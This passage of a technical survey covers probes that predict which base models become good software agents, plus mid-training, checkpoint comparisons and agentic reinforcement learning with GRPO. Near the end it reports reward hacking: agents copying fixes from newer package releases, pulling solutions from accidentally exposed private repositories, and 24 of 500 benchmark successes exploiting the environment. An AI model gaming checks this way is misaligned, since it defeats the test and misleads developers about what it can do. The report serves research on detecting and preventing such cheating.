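T\* = min{T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1}

Here C is the set of steps that change the code, P≤T is the combined patch from the changes up to step T, and V is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent edits a date parser at step 6 and the tests still fail. The tests pass after it edits a second file at step 11, and it tidies a comment at step 13. The decisive step is 11, so the base model sees everything up to step 10, including the first edit.

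Yu and colleagues built three probes around this step:

- Decisive-action bits per byte measures how probable the base model finds the action that solved the task. It adds up −log₂ p over the tokens of the action, where p is the probability the model gives to each token, and divides by the action's length in bytes. A lower figure is better. The calculation ignores the punctuation of the tool call, so that a model does not lose marks for an unfamiliar format.
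- Patch MCQ is a multiple-choice question with four options. One is the action that solved the task, and the others are plausible actions by other models that failed the tests from the same starting point. The model sees each question with the options in four different orders, and the method averages the results to cancel any preference for a particular letter.
- Prefix-conditioned pass@K lets the base model take over at the decisive step. It has up to three steps to finish the job, and K independent tries. Any patch that passes the tests counts.

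The third probe shows that a score of zero can hide a lot of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base version solved nothing when it started from the task statement. When it took over from another agent at the decisive step, it solved 77.6% of the SWE-bench Verified cases within 16 tries, and 41.7% of cases from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long software tasks. Nemotron Nano solved 26.5% and 2.5%. These figures don't measure what the models could do alone, because the other agent had already found the relevant files, worked out the cause and perhaps made half of the repair. All the cases were also tasks that a leading agent had solved.

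### Predicting which models will become good agents

Developers want to know which base model is worth expensive post-training. Yu and colleagues therefore applied the probes to ten base models and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the results with the post-trained versions' SWE-bench Verified scores. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

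| Probe | Trajectories from DeepSWE | Trajectories from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive-action bits per byte | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@16 | 0.952 | 0.988 |

The DeepSWE column is the harder test because the probes and the later scores come from different benchmarks. For comparison, HumanEval and MBPP, which are both sets of short programming problems, had correlations of −0.394 and 0.091. Base models scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, while the agentic scores ranged from 39% to 81%. RepoBench, which tests code completion across several files, had a much higher correlation of 0.830.

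Restricting the first probe to the decisive step raised its correlation from 0.915 to 0.964 on the DeepSWE trajectories. Ignoring the tool-call punctuation also helped. Both results suggest that knowledge of the right repair carries over to later performance more than familiarity with how agent transcripts look.

The correlations suggest that much of the difference between these agents already exists before post-training. But a developer that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, which would produce the same pattern even if the base model mattered less. The sample has only ten models, and Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But when they fine-tuned three of the base models in exactly the same way, the models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. All three probes ranked the models in this order when built from SWE-bench Pro trajectories, but two of the probes swapped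 a pair when built from DeepSWE trajectories.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a separate NVIDIA study by many of the same researchers, found the approach less useful for finer decisions. The researchers tried several measures to choose between training recipes for the same model. Among the likelihood measures they tried on trajectories, bits per byte at decisive steps correlated best with later results, but not closely enough to guide their choices, so they used short fine-tuning runs instead. A probe may be able to distinguish DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Nemotron Nano but not two versions of Nemotron from each other.

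### Agent work as an exam

*APTBench* is an earlier attempt at the same problem that needs fewer resources. Qin, Xi and colleagues turned successful trajectories and other records of agent work into 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about web research. In one type of question, the base model reads the first part of a trajectory and chooses the most sensible plan for the next step. In another, it writes the next command, and only an exact match counts. Other questions cover skills such as locating a bug or checking whether a web page supports a statement. Most prompts begin with three worked examples.

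The software scores ranged from 22.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.6% for Kimi K2. Models of similar size differed greatly, with Qwen3-4B scoring 38.8% and SmolLM3-3B 24.3%. Qin, Xi and colleagues attribute such gaps to whether the developer had prepared the pretraining data for agentic use, but they did not test this experimentally. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small model pretrained for agentic work, describes using the benchmark to follow progress during pretraining.

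Answer format can also distort scores on these static questions. GLM-4.5 scored zero on writing the next command in a repair, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0%. The larger model probably wrote its commands in a form that the exact-match rule rejected.

A more serious problem is that many of the answers are wrong or ambiguous. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions, mostly with automated review, and classed 727 (43.2%) as invalid, including 90.5% of those about handling errors. One of these asks how a dataset was processed, and its official answer is to reinstall a software package. In another question, two options have identical text but only one counts as correct.

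Yet *APTBench* still predicts later performance well. Across the same ten base models, the rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.879 for its software average and 0.903 for its web research average. A test with so many faulty questions can still rank models correctly if better models do better on the valid ones. But it is odd that the web research questions predict software repair at least as well as the software questions do. Both sets probably reflect the general quality of a base model. This is a reason for caution with the decisive-step probes too, since a high correlation alone does not show that a probe measures agentic ability in particular.

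### How much do the borrowed openings help?

The three-step opening in ASAP invites the objection that another model has done part of the work. Qin, Huang and colleagues tested shorter openings on 100 repairs:

| Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| One | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| Three | 33.0% | 42.0% |

The borrowed opening steps account for about a quarter of Qwen3.5's score and a third of MiMo's. They may help by demonstrating the format, by pointing to the right files, or both. Without them, Qwen3.5 still solves 24% of tasks and MiMo 28%, so they can't explain most of the result. Replacing them with steps written by GLM-5.3-Flash changed scores by at most three points.

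The objection is much stronger against prefix-conditioned pass@K, because the borrowed prefix ends just before the last necessary change and most of the difficulty may lie in the earlier steps. A base model that passes this test can recognise and write a repair once someone has assembled the evidence, but it might still be unable to find that evidence, which is what an agent spends much of its time doing.

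### Base models that have already seen agents at work

The more serious objection is that a recent base model may already have had agentic training. Developers now often include agent trajectories in mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on one of the six models tested with ASAP, describes adding synthetic agent trajectories on a large scale at this stage. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), increased their share in the later stages. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes mid-training a Qwen3-Next model on trajectories from five scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. The ASAP tests used Qwen3.5 models instead, but similar training would explain why Qwen3.5 was the only base model to score above zero in NVIDIA's standard scaffold.

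Exposure to agent trajectories during pretraining does not guarantee a high score, since GLM-4.5 solved only 16 to 20% of the repairs. But if a base model was trained on such trajectories, a high score is no evidence that training on ordinary text produces a lot of agentic ability that the right prompt could bring out.

Experiments on mid-training give some idea of what trajectories add. Singhal and colleagues took a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens, once with agent trajectories as about a tenth of the mix and once without any. They then fine-tuned each version, and the original, in the same way. These are the resulting scores on SWE-bench Verified:

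| Scaffold | No mid-training | Mid-training without trajectories | Mid-training with trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% |
| Average of six scaffolds | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% |

Trajectories produced most of the gain, and the gain was largest in the scaffolds where the model had been weak. In OpenHands, where it was already strongest, mid-training added only about four points. Much of what the model learned from the trajectories therefore seems to have been how to work in different scaffolds. This makes the format explanation somewhat more plausible again, because using scaffolds takes more than writing valid calls in one of them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

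Other results suggest that training adds new ability. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI Team describes a checkpoint trained on difficult reasoning but no tool-use data. After the same agentic fine-tuning, it did much worse than Qwen's 35-billion-parameter base model on most agentic benchmarks. Adding trajectories during pretraining narrowed the gap substantially and made later reinforcement learning more stable and effective. The team also compared checkpoints from before and after a late stage of training on reasoning and agentic data, again with identical fine-tuning. The function-calling score barely changed, from 67.8% to 69.2%, but the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 31.0% to 54.2%. As in the stage-by-stage ASAP test, accuracy in calling tools did not track success in completing tasks.

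*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) likewise reports higher pass@k on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in conversations with a simulated customer, after the model's developers added trajectories to mid-training. If the trajectories only made existing successes more frequent, the gain in pass@k should shrink as k grows.

The cleanest estimate of what a base model can do without this exposure therefore comes from the ASAP study's stage 2 checkpoint, which solved about 10% of the repairs when given a suitable format and a borrowed opening. That is well above zero but far below the best base models of 2026. It is also a result from only one model, whose short context may have held it back. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), another study of mid-training, justifies adding trajectories on the grounds that conventional training data doesn't match the work of an agent. The hypothesis about chat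 models relies on the same reasoning, but *daVinci-Dev* applies the remedy before post-training. A chat model from 2023 was built on an older kind of base model, so we can't use the high scores of 2026 base models to judge how much ability its chat training left unused. Comparisons between released base, chat and agentic checkpoints have the same problem whenever the base version has already been trained on agent trajectories.

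## What do comparisons of base, chat and agentic checkpoints show?

Chat models gain a great deal from agentic training. The chat versions of two open models repaired between 2% and 22% of software bugs. After fine-tuning on trajectories, which are records of agents doing tasks, the two models repaired 40% and 64%. In the controlled studies, most of the gain comes from post-training on trajectories, and agentic mid-training usually adds a few points. It is less clear that the chat models already had the ability, because the trajectories usually came from stronger models.

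### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR ran an early comparison of this kind in March 2024, alongside its elicitation guidelines. It tested the base version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases of the model in the same simple scaffold, which read actions from the model's text and let it use a command line and Python. The base version was also shown an example of an agent at work. Each attempt had a limit of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

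The 195 tasks included repairing faulty servers, building a small web service, and answering questions from GAIA and GPQA. The base version succeeded on 5% and the June release on 30%. METR then tried to raise the June release's score by switching to OpenAI's function-calling format and adding tools for browsing and editing files. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

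OpenAI's post-training had therefore improved GPT-4 as an agent far more than METR's later work did, even though the result was mainly a chat model that could also request functions. The hypothesis concerns the ability left untapped after chat training, and METR's work added only eight points. But METR never used demonstrations of agent work to fine-tune the model that proposed the actions, and that kind of training later brought the largest gains.

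METR listed several reasons to distrust the exact figures. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would probably have narrowed the gap. Later results make this more likely, since some newer base models solve over a third of software repair tasks when the task is presented as a document to continue. METR also picked tasks that it expected to separate these agents. It kept some groups of tasks only after an agent running GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group, which may have exaggerated the differences.

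Another problem is that question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight, so the jump from 5% to 30% reflects better answers as well as better agentic work.

### A cleaner comparison

Open weights allow a better experiment, which would ideally compare three checkpoints from a single pretraining run: the base model, a version with only chat training, and a version with the same chat training plus agentic tasks. All three would attempt the same agentic tasks with the same scaffold and token budget, and would also take a question-answering test.

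Comparing checkpoints in the same scaffold can still be unfair, because the measured effect of training can depend on the scaffold. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, compares versions of the larger model, Super, with and without agentic mid-training. After both versions received the same fine-tuning, the mid-trained one scored higher on SWE-bench Verified by 0.6 points in OpenHands and 13.4 points in Codex. It would be better to run every checkpoint in several scaffolds and report both the average and the best score.

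Suitable sets of three checkpoints are also rare. NVIDIA released base and post-trained versions of both models, but it mixed chat, reasoning and agentic data in the same fine-tuning stage, so neither model has a released version with only chat training. The ten model pairs that Yu and colleagues used for their probes also lack one, since each pair consists of a base version and a finished release.

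### Subtracting the gain on questions

Suppose we do have a chat checkpoint and an agentic checkpoint from the same base. The agentic one may score higher on agentic tasks simply because it is a better model overall. A simple correction is to subtract its gain on question answering:

D = (A_agentic − A_chat) − (Q_agentic − Q_chat)

Suppose agentic training raises the score on agentic tasks (A) from 20% to 50% and the score on questions (Q) from 60% to 64%. D is the gain in A minus the gain in Q, or 30 − 4 = 26 points. Economists call this kind of estimate a difference in differences.

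The estimate assumes that general improvement would raise both scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful when the scores start far apart, because a rise from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while a rise from 5% to 10% barely reduces them. The estimate also assumes that the checkpoints differ only in agentic training and that both had equally suitable prompts and scaffolds.

A drop in question-answering scores can inflate D, as results from Singhal and colleagues show. The mid-training described earlier raised the SWE-bench Verified score of Lightning, the smaller Nemotron model, by 3.8 points in OpenHands. But at the learning rate they chose for this model, it also lowered the MATH-500 score from 79.7% to 61.7%. D is therefore 21.8 points, 18 of which come from the drop in MATH-500. With MMLU as the question-answering test, D is only 6.4 points, because the MMLU score fell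 by 2.6 points.

The same training can appear to raise or lower a model's ability, depending on the test. *daVinci-Dev* gives scores for the base versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 model family, before and after mid-training on code changes and agent trajectories. I combine these scores below with the SWE-bench Verified gains after identical fine-tuning.

| Change with mid-training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
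|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, after fine-tuning | +0.6 points | +1.2 points |
| GPQA, before fine-tuning | +0.7 points | +1.6 points |
| HumanEval, before fine-tuning | +23.3 points | +12.5 points |

D is about zero for both models when the comparison is GPQA. It is about −23 and −11 when the comparison is HumanEval, where each problem also needs only a single answer, a short program. Part of the HumanEval gain probably came from the base models learning to produce the expected output, which fine-tuning would have taught them anyway. All three tests should come after the same fine-tuning.

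D measures how much more the training helped with agentic tasks than with questions. Even a perfect estimate of D wouldn't show that the ability was already there, because a model that learned new agentic skills would have a high D too. To argue that the ability existed before the training, we also need to know how much training it took and whether the training data could have taught the skill.

### One model family, from chat to agent

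Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, allows a nearly ideal comparison. Alibaba released a base version and a chat version, and other researchers have trained both as agents. Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, is a less suitable agentic checkpoint because coding models typically get extra pretraining on code as well as agentic training.

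Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report web research scores for three versions of the model, all using the same tools. The first is the chat release, and the second is the base version fine-tuned on conversations and agent trajectories. The third, AgentFounder, received about 300 billion tokens of agentic pretraining before the same fine-tuning. The benchmarks include BrowseComp, whose questions require facts that are hard to find online, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which consists of expert-level questions.

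| Version | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat release | 0.5% | 13.5% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Base, fine-tuned as an agent | 28.6% | 35.6% | 71.8% | 27.0% |
| AgentFounder | 39.9% | 43.3% | 72.8% | 31.5% |

The chat release almost never succeeded on the English BrowseComp, but a version made from the same base succeeded more than a quarter of the time. On ACEBench, a test of general tool use, the chat release scored 67.2, close to AgentFounder's 70.0, so calling tools was not the main obstacle.

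Of the tests in the table, HLE is the closest to a question-answering test. Using it to compare the chat release with the fine-tuned base gives a D of 14.3 points for English BrowseComp, 8.3 for Chinese BrowseComp and 22.1 for GAIA. These figures are probably too low, because the models could search the web during HLE, so a better agent would score higher on it too.

In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from the chat version itself and trained it for software repair. They used a group of agents to turn code changes on GitHub into 100,000 repair tasks with working environments and tests, leaving out the projects in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted 25,000 of the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 71,498 of its trajectories. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22% to 64%, although the final score is given as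 60% in one passage of the paper. Even if the same training had raised a question-answering score by ten points, D would be 32.

The hypothesis predicts this, but tens of thousands of examples from a stronger model could also teach a lot about repairing software. Results with the same base model suggest that the content of the data matters greatly. In the ASAP study, tuning the base version on 70,000 examples raised its score to only 19.6%. The studies do not isolate the effect of the data, because their starting checkpoints and test set-ups also differed. Still, the number of examples is a poor measure of elicitation effort.

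### Smaller amounts of agent data

*SWE-smith* (2025) needed far fewer trajectories. Its researchers generated about 50,000 repair tasks from 128 GitHub projects and fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,016 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With fine-tuning alone, the resulting model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Song and colleagues later measured the original chat model at 2.2% and 10.6% in two scaffolds, so the gain was roughly 30 to 38 points.

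Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem of a stronger teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSWE-Preview, a 2025 model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, started from the chat version of Qwen3-32B. According to the comparison in *daVinci-Dev*, it reached 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified with reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning on demonstrations, so a chat model can become a fairly capable agent without imitating a better one. Two other groups got higher scores, 52.6% and 54.6%, by fine-tuning the same chat model on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning may itself teach new skills, so the 42.2% can't be read purely as a measure of ability the chat model already had.

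### Equal agent data from different starting points

Giving several checkpoints the same agent data is another way to find out what earlier training contributes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kimi-Dev* with four stages of one model. The first stage was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. They then mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens of GitHub issues, code changes and synthetic examples, fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and finally applied reinforcement learning.

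The last two stages trained the model on single answers. A fixed program prompted it to name the files that needed changing, then to write the repair or a test, so it never had to decide what to do next. Reinforcement learning rewarded repairs that passed the tests. Like a chat model, the resulting model had learned component skills without much practice at running a whole task. However, about half of the mid-training tokens came from synthetic data with reasoning and agentic patterns, which was repeated four times.

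Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned all four checkpoints on between 100 and 5,016 of the SWE-smith trajectories. The base model reached its best score with all 5,016 trajectories, or about 400 million tokens. The checkpoint from the end of reinforcement learning matched that score with only 100 trajectories, or about 8 million tokens.

A hundred trajectories can't have taught the model much about repairing software, so this is good evidence that training on single answers can leave a model with agentic ability that light tuning brings out. Before any agent tuning, the final checkpoint did worse in the agent scaffold than the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the fixed program's format. Once the checkpoints had some agent tuning, the final one did best in nearly every comparison.

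Most of the advantage came from mid-training, though. With 200 or more trajectories, the mid-trained checkpoint did about as well as the two later ones. The gain also came more from writing better repairs than from recovering from mistakes. In 1,500 attempts after full tuning, the first completed repair was correct 484 times for the version tuned from the base model and 605 times for the one tuned from the final checkpoint. Further work fixed another 94 and 113 cases, respectively, so better first repairs accounted for 121 of the 140 extra successes. This split is approximate because another language model labelled the stages of each attempt, and the later successes may partly reflect better test writing.

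The advantage depended on the quality of the agent data. *daVinci-Dev* repeated part of the comparison with a stronger training set of about 18,500 trajectories in which GLM-4.6 passed all the tests. The researchers also mid-trained their own models on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests (proposed code changes), with the problem and relevant files placed before the edits.

| Starting checkpoint | After SWE-smith trajectories | After GLM-4.6 trajectories |
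|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mid-trained on pull requests | 39.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mid-trained on pull requests | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Kimi-Dev, after reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 56.2% |

With the SWE-smith trajectories, Kimi-Dev scored more than ten points above its base model, but with the stronger set the two were level, despite Kimi-Dev's additional training. The benefit of mid-training on pull requests also shrank with the stronger set, from 8.4 points to 1.6 for the larger model. Good trajectories seem to teach or bring out much of what mid-training would otherwise provide.

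The table also allows a rough check on the effect of chat training. SWE-agent-LM-32B was also trained on the SWE-smith trajectories, and it scored 40.2%, about five points higher than the 32-billion-parameter base model. Its chat training evidently did no lasting damage, but it also had extra pretraining on code, which could account for the whole difference. A cleaner test would train a base model and its chat version on the same trajectories.

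### Agentic pretraining before equal fine-tuning

Su and colleagues designed their study to measure the effect of agentic pretraining. They wanted to expose the model to many kinds of agentic behaviour before training it to imitate complete demonstrations. One part of the data contained questions with a plan and a first tool call, which a language model wrote without running the tool. Another part reused old trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, they added alternative actions and trained the model on both the choice of action and its result.

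They crossed two starting points, the ordinary base and the agentic one, with three fine-tuning sets. These sets combined conversations and trajectories in different ways, and one used summarised reasoning. The gains from agentic pretraining were:

| Fine-tuning set | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.5 | +5.8 | +5.8 | +6.9 | +5.8 |
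| B | +11.3 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +4.5 | +6.1 |
| C | +14.3 | +7.6 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +6.5 |

The average gain is about six points with every set, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one recipe. Gains on individual benchmarks vary much more, from 4.5 to 14.3 points on English BrowseComp and from 1.0 to 5.8 on GAIA. The ordinary base already scored between 67% and 72% on GAIA after fine-tuning, so agentic pretraining had less room to raise the score.

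In shorter runs of 50 billion tokens, Su and colleagues also measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On English BrowseComp, agentic pretraining raised this rate from 38.0% to about 50%, while the success rate for single attempts rose from 26.9% to 31.4%. The model therefore solved a wider range of tasks, as well as solving the same ones more reliably. *Youtu-LLM* reports a similar pattern in a much smaller model. With comparable post-training, agentic mid-training raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved within eight attempts from 26.2% to 33.4%, and the gain grew with the number of attempts.

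The Nemotron experiments used much more fine-tuning, up to 100 billion tokens. With that much fine-tuning, 500 billion tokens of mid-training still improved Lightning's score by 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.0 on a version covering several programming languages, and 3.5 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The share of tasks solved within three attempts also rose.

Part of the SWE-bench Pro gain may have come from using less context. Without mid-training, 91 of 2,193 attempts failed because they filled the 256,000-token context, compared with 13 with it. The difference of 78 is 3.6% of all attempts, about the size of the whole gain, though some of those 78 would still have failed for other reasons.

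For the larger Super model, Singhal and colleagues varied both mid-training and the amount of fine-tuning. The clearest result was on the DeepSWE benchmark:

| Mid-training | After 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning | After 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| 280 billion tokens | 12.4% | 15.7% |

On DeepSWE, mid-training with the shorter fine-tuning scored about the same as three times as much fine-tuning without mid-training. The gains from the two partly overlap, since mid-training added 6.0 points with the shorter fine-tuning and 4.0 with the longer. With the longer fine-tuning, mid-training also raised SWE-bench Verified by 1.4 points and BrowseComp by 3.0, but lowered SWE-bench Pro by 2.1. Each result comes from a single training run, and DeepSWE scores vary by about two points from run to run.

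Question answering did not generally improve alongside these gains. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training, the base model's average went from 79.7% to 79.8% on knowledge tests and from 87.5% to 86.7% on common-sense tests. Super's average gain of 8.6 points across five less familiar scaffolds would therefore give a D of about 8 or 9. The same caution applies here, because question answering was tested before fine-tuning and agentic tasks after it.

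### What the finished release adds

NVIDIA's released Super model went through a much longer post-training process than the experimental versions. It included two stages of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and human preferences, and training of specialist models whose skills the final model then learned. This allows a rough comparison with the version that had 65 billion tokens of mid-training and a short agentic fine-tuning:

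| Benchmark | After short fine-tuning | Finished release |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 35.2% to 53.9%, depending on scaffold | 62.7% |

The full process added almost nothing to the score on SWE-bench Pro but more than doubled it on the long tasks in DeepSWE. This comparison can't show which stage was responsible for the gain, because the finished model also learned from different data and the evaluation set-ups may have differed. It does suggest that a short fine-tuning run can nearly match the full process on one agentic benchmark and fall far short of it on another.

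Learning from stronger teachers is a confound here too, and it starts before post-training. NVIDIA trained both base models for 1 trillion tokens to imitate the predictions of larger Nemotron models. During fine-tuning, both models learned from responses by Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, among others. Comparing the base and final versions therefore can't separate a model's own potential from what it learned from its teachers.

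Yu and colleagues give a lower estimate of what short fine-tuning can do. They fine-tuned three base models identically on 16.8 billion tokens, and the models scored 7 to 10 points below the official releases on SWE-bench Verified. The base models had started with low scores, so fine-tuning still closed most of the gap, although the unfamiliar scaffold partly explains those low scores.

### Dividing the gain between stages

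The gains from post-training and mid-training overlap, so the share we assign to each depends on which we count first. The Qwen2.5-72B base model scored 38.0% after training on the weaker agent data and 58.2% with both the better data and mid-training on pull requests, a gain of 20.2 points. If we count the better data first, it accounts for 18.6 points and mid-training for 1.6, but if we count mid-training first, the split is 11.8 and 8.4. Averaging the two orders assigns about 75% of the gain to post-training data and 25% to mid-training. The same calculation for the 32-billion-parameter model gives about 85% and 15%.

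Results on web research are similar. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the Qwen3 chat release scored 15.8%, the base model fine-tuned as an agent scored 40.8%, and AgentFounder scored 46.9%. Agentic post-training therefore accounts for about 80% of the difference between the chat release and AgentFounder, and agentic pretraining for the remaining 20%. This split can only be calculated by changing the post-training first and the pretraining second, because nobody tested AgentFounder's base with Alibaba's chat training.

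Mid-training mattered more on the hardest tasks. For Super on DeepSWE, it accounts for slightly more than half of the 9.3-point gain when the two orders are averaged. That split understates the role of post-training as a whole because it counts only the fine-tuning beyond the first 33 billion tokens.

The names of the training stages can also hide that they use the same material. In *daVinci-Dev*, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% after mid-training that included agent trajectories, with no fine-tuning. The ordinary base model scored 56.6% after fine-tuning on the successful trajectories from the same collection. Nearly all of the first model's ability came from a stage called mid-training and all of the second's from one called post-training, but both models learned from GLM-4.6's trajectories.

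## What has agentic reinforcement learning covered since 2024?

Since 2024, developers have used agentic reinforcement learning mostly for coding, web search and tool use in simulated workplaces, where results can be checked by a program or against a known answer. They have used it much less for tasks that have unclear goals, produce results that are hard to check, or take many hours. Reinforcement learning is only part of agentic training, and models usually learn from other agents' trajectories first. In one well-documented recipe, a later round of supervised fine-tuning raised the score on command-line tasks more than reinforcement learning had.

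### Comparing attempts at the same task

Each training environment has a starting state, a set of tools and a check on the outcome. In a bug-fixing task, the starting state is a copy of the project from before its developers fixed the bug, and the check runs the project's tests. The model attempts the task many times from the same starting state, and the training algorithm compares the results. Nobody has to supply a correct trajectory or grade individual steps.

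Many developers make this comparison with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose a model makes G attempts at a task and gets the rewards r_1 to r_G. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, defines the advantage of attempt *i* as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if two of eight attempts at a repair pass the tests, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The values depend on how common success is:

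| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | Undefined | Undefined |

A rare success or failure therefore has a strong effect on the model. If all eight attempts get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and training discards the group. Some developers leave out the division. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on the model, describes subtracting only the mean, which would give 0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

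This method can't learn from a task the model never solves. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time, while a group of 128 contains one about 72% of the time. The K2 team used 128 attempts per task to train tool use and 32 for search. Developers also add agent trajectories to mid-training so that the model sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning starts. Even so, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the training can widen the range of tasks a model solves, rather than only draw out existing ability.

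All the actions in an attempt normally share one advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in an attempt that eventually succeeds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two open models, describes a partial remedy that gives malformed tool calls no credit in successful attempts and a larger penalty in failed ones. The K2 team trains only on the tokens that the model wrote, not on the replies from tools.

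Training should treat a fault in the environment differently from a mistake by the model. If a sandbox crashes and the attempt scores zero, training will discourage actions that may have been right. When this happens, the K2 team discards the whole group of attempts. Crashes are more common in long attempts with many tool calls, so removing only the crashed ones would bias the comparison.

Xiaomi's reinforcement learning is hard to describe as a modest elicitation effort. It took a lot of computation because the attempts were long. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one.

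### Checking the outcome

The tests for a software task may be wrong. For tasks with a known fix, Xiaomi requires the relevant tests to fail before the fix and pass after it, with the same result in eight reruns. A coding agent then attempts each task four times, and a second agent looks for wrong solutions that pass and correct ones that fail.

Other domains need their own checks. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the agent must write an input that triggers a particular bug, and it succeeds only if the crash has the right type and location. For web search, the K2 team uses a language model to compare the submitted answer with the correct answer. The team's tool-use tasks run on real database snapshots, so a program can check the database's final state. A language model judges whatever the program can't check.

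Developers have begun to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single right answer. For open-ended design tasks, Xiaomi's grader compares the finished websites or slides from a group of attempts and rewards the clearly better ones. Moonshot checks whether the task succeeded and also uses models to grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. These rewards allow training on more kinds of work, but the agent may learn to raise its score without doing better work.

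Agents can exploit exact checks too. In Xiaomi's software tasks, some agents installed a newer release of the package they were supposed to repair and copied the fix. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions, restricted network access and had another agent search for remaining loopholes until it found none. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. The K2 team accidentally gave its sandboxes access to the team's private code repositories, where agents could find solutions.

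Cheating can also inflate the scores that developers report after training. The K2 team audited 500 successful runs by its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that 24 had exploited something in the environment. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI brought tool use into large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025 with o3, a reasoning model, and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The company did not publish the training tasks. Open developers were still trying different forms of this training that year. Kimi-Dev was trained on single answers, while DeepSWE-Preview was trained on its own attempts to repair software.

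Training mixtures had become broader by 2026. *Kimi K2.5* describes training for coding, search, producing documents and other files, and having a main agent delegate parts of a task to other agents. Some training tasks require many separate searches, which one agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. The instructions don't mention dividing the work, but doing so makes success more likely. According to Kimi's website, the released model can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 tool calls.

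Xiaomi gives the clearest breakdown of a training mixture:

| Domain | Share of reinforcement-learning tasks |
|---|---|
| Coding, including programming contests | 68% |
| Visual design | 13% |
| General tool use | 12% |
| Cybersecurity | 4% |
| Following information in the context | 3% |

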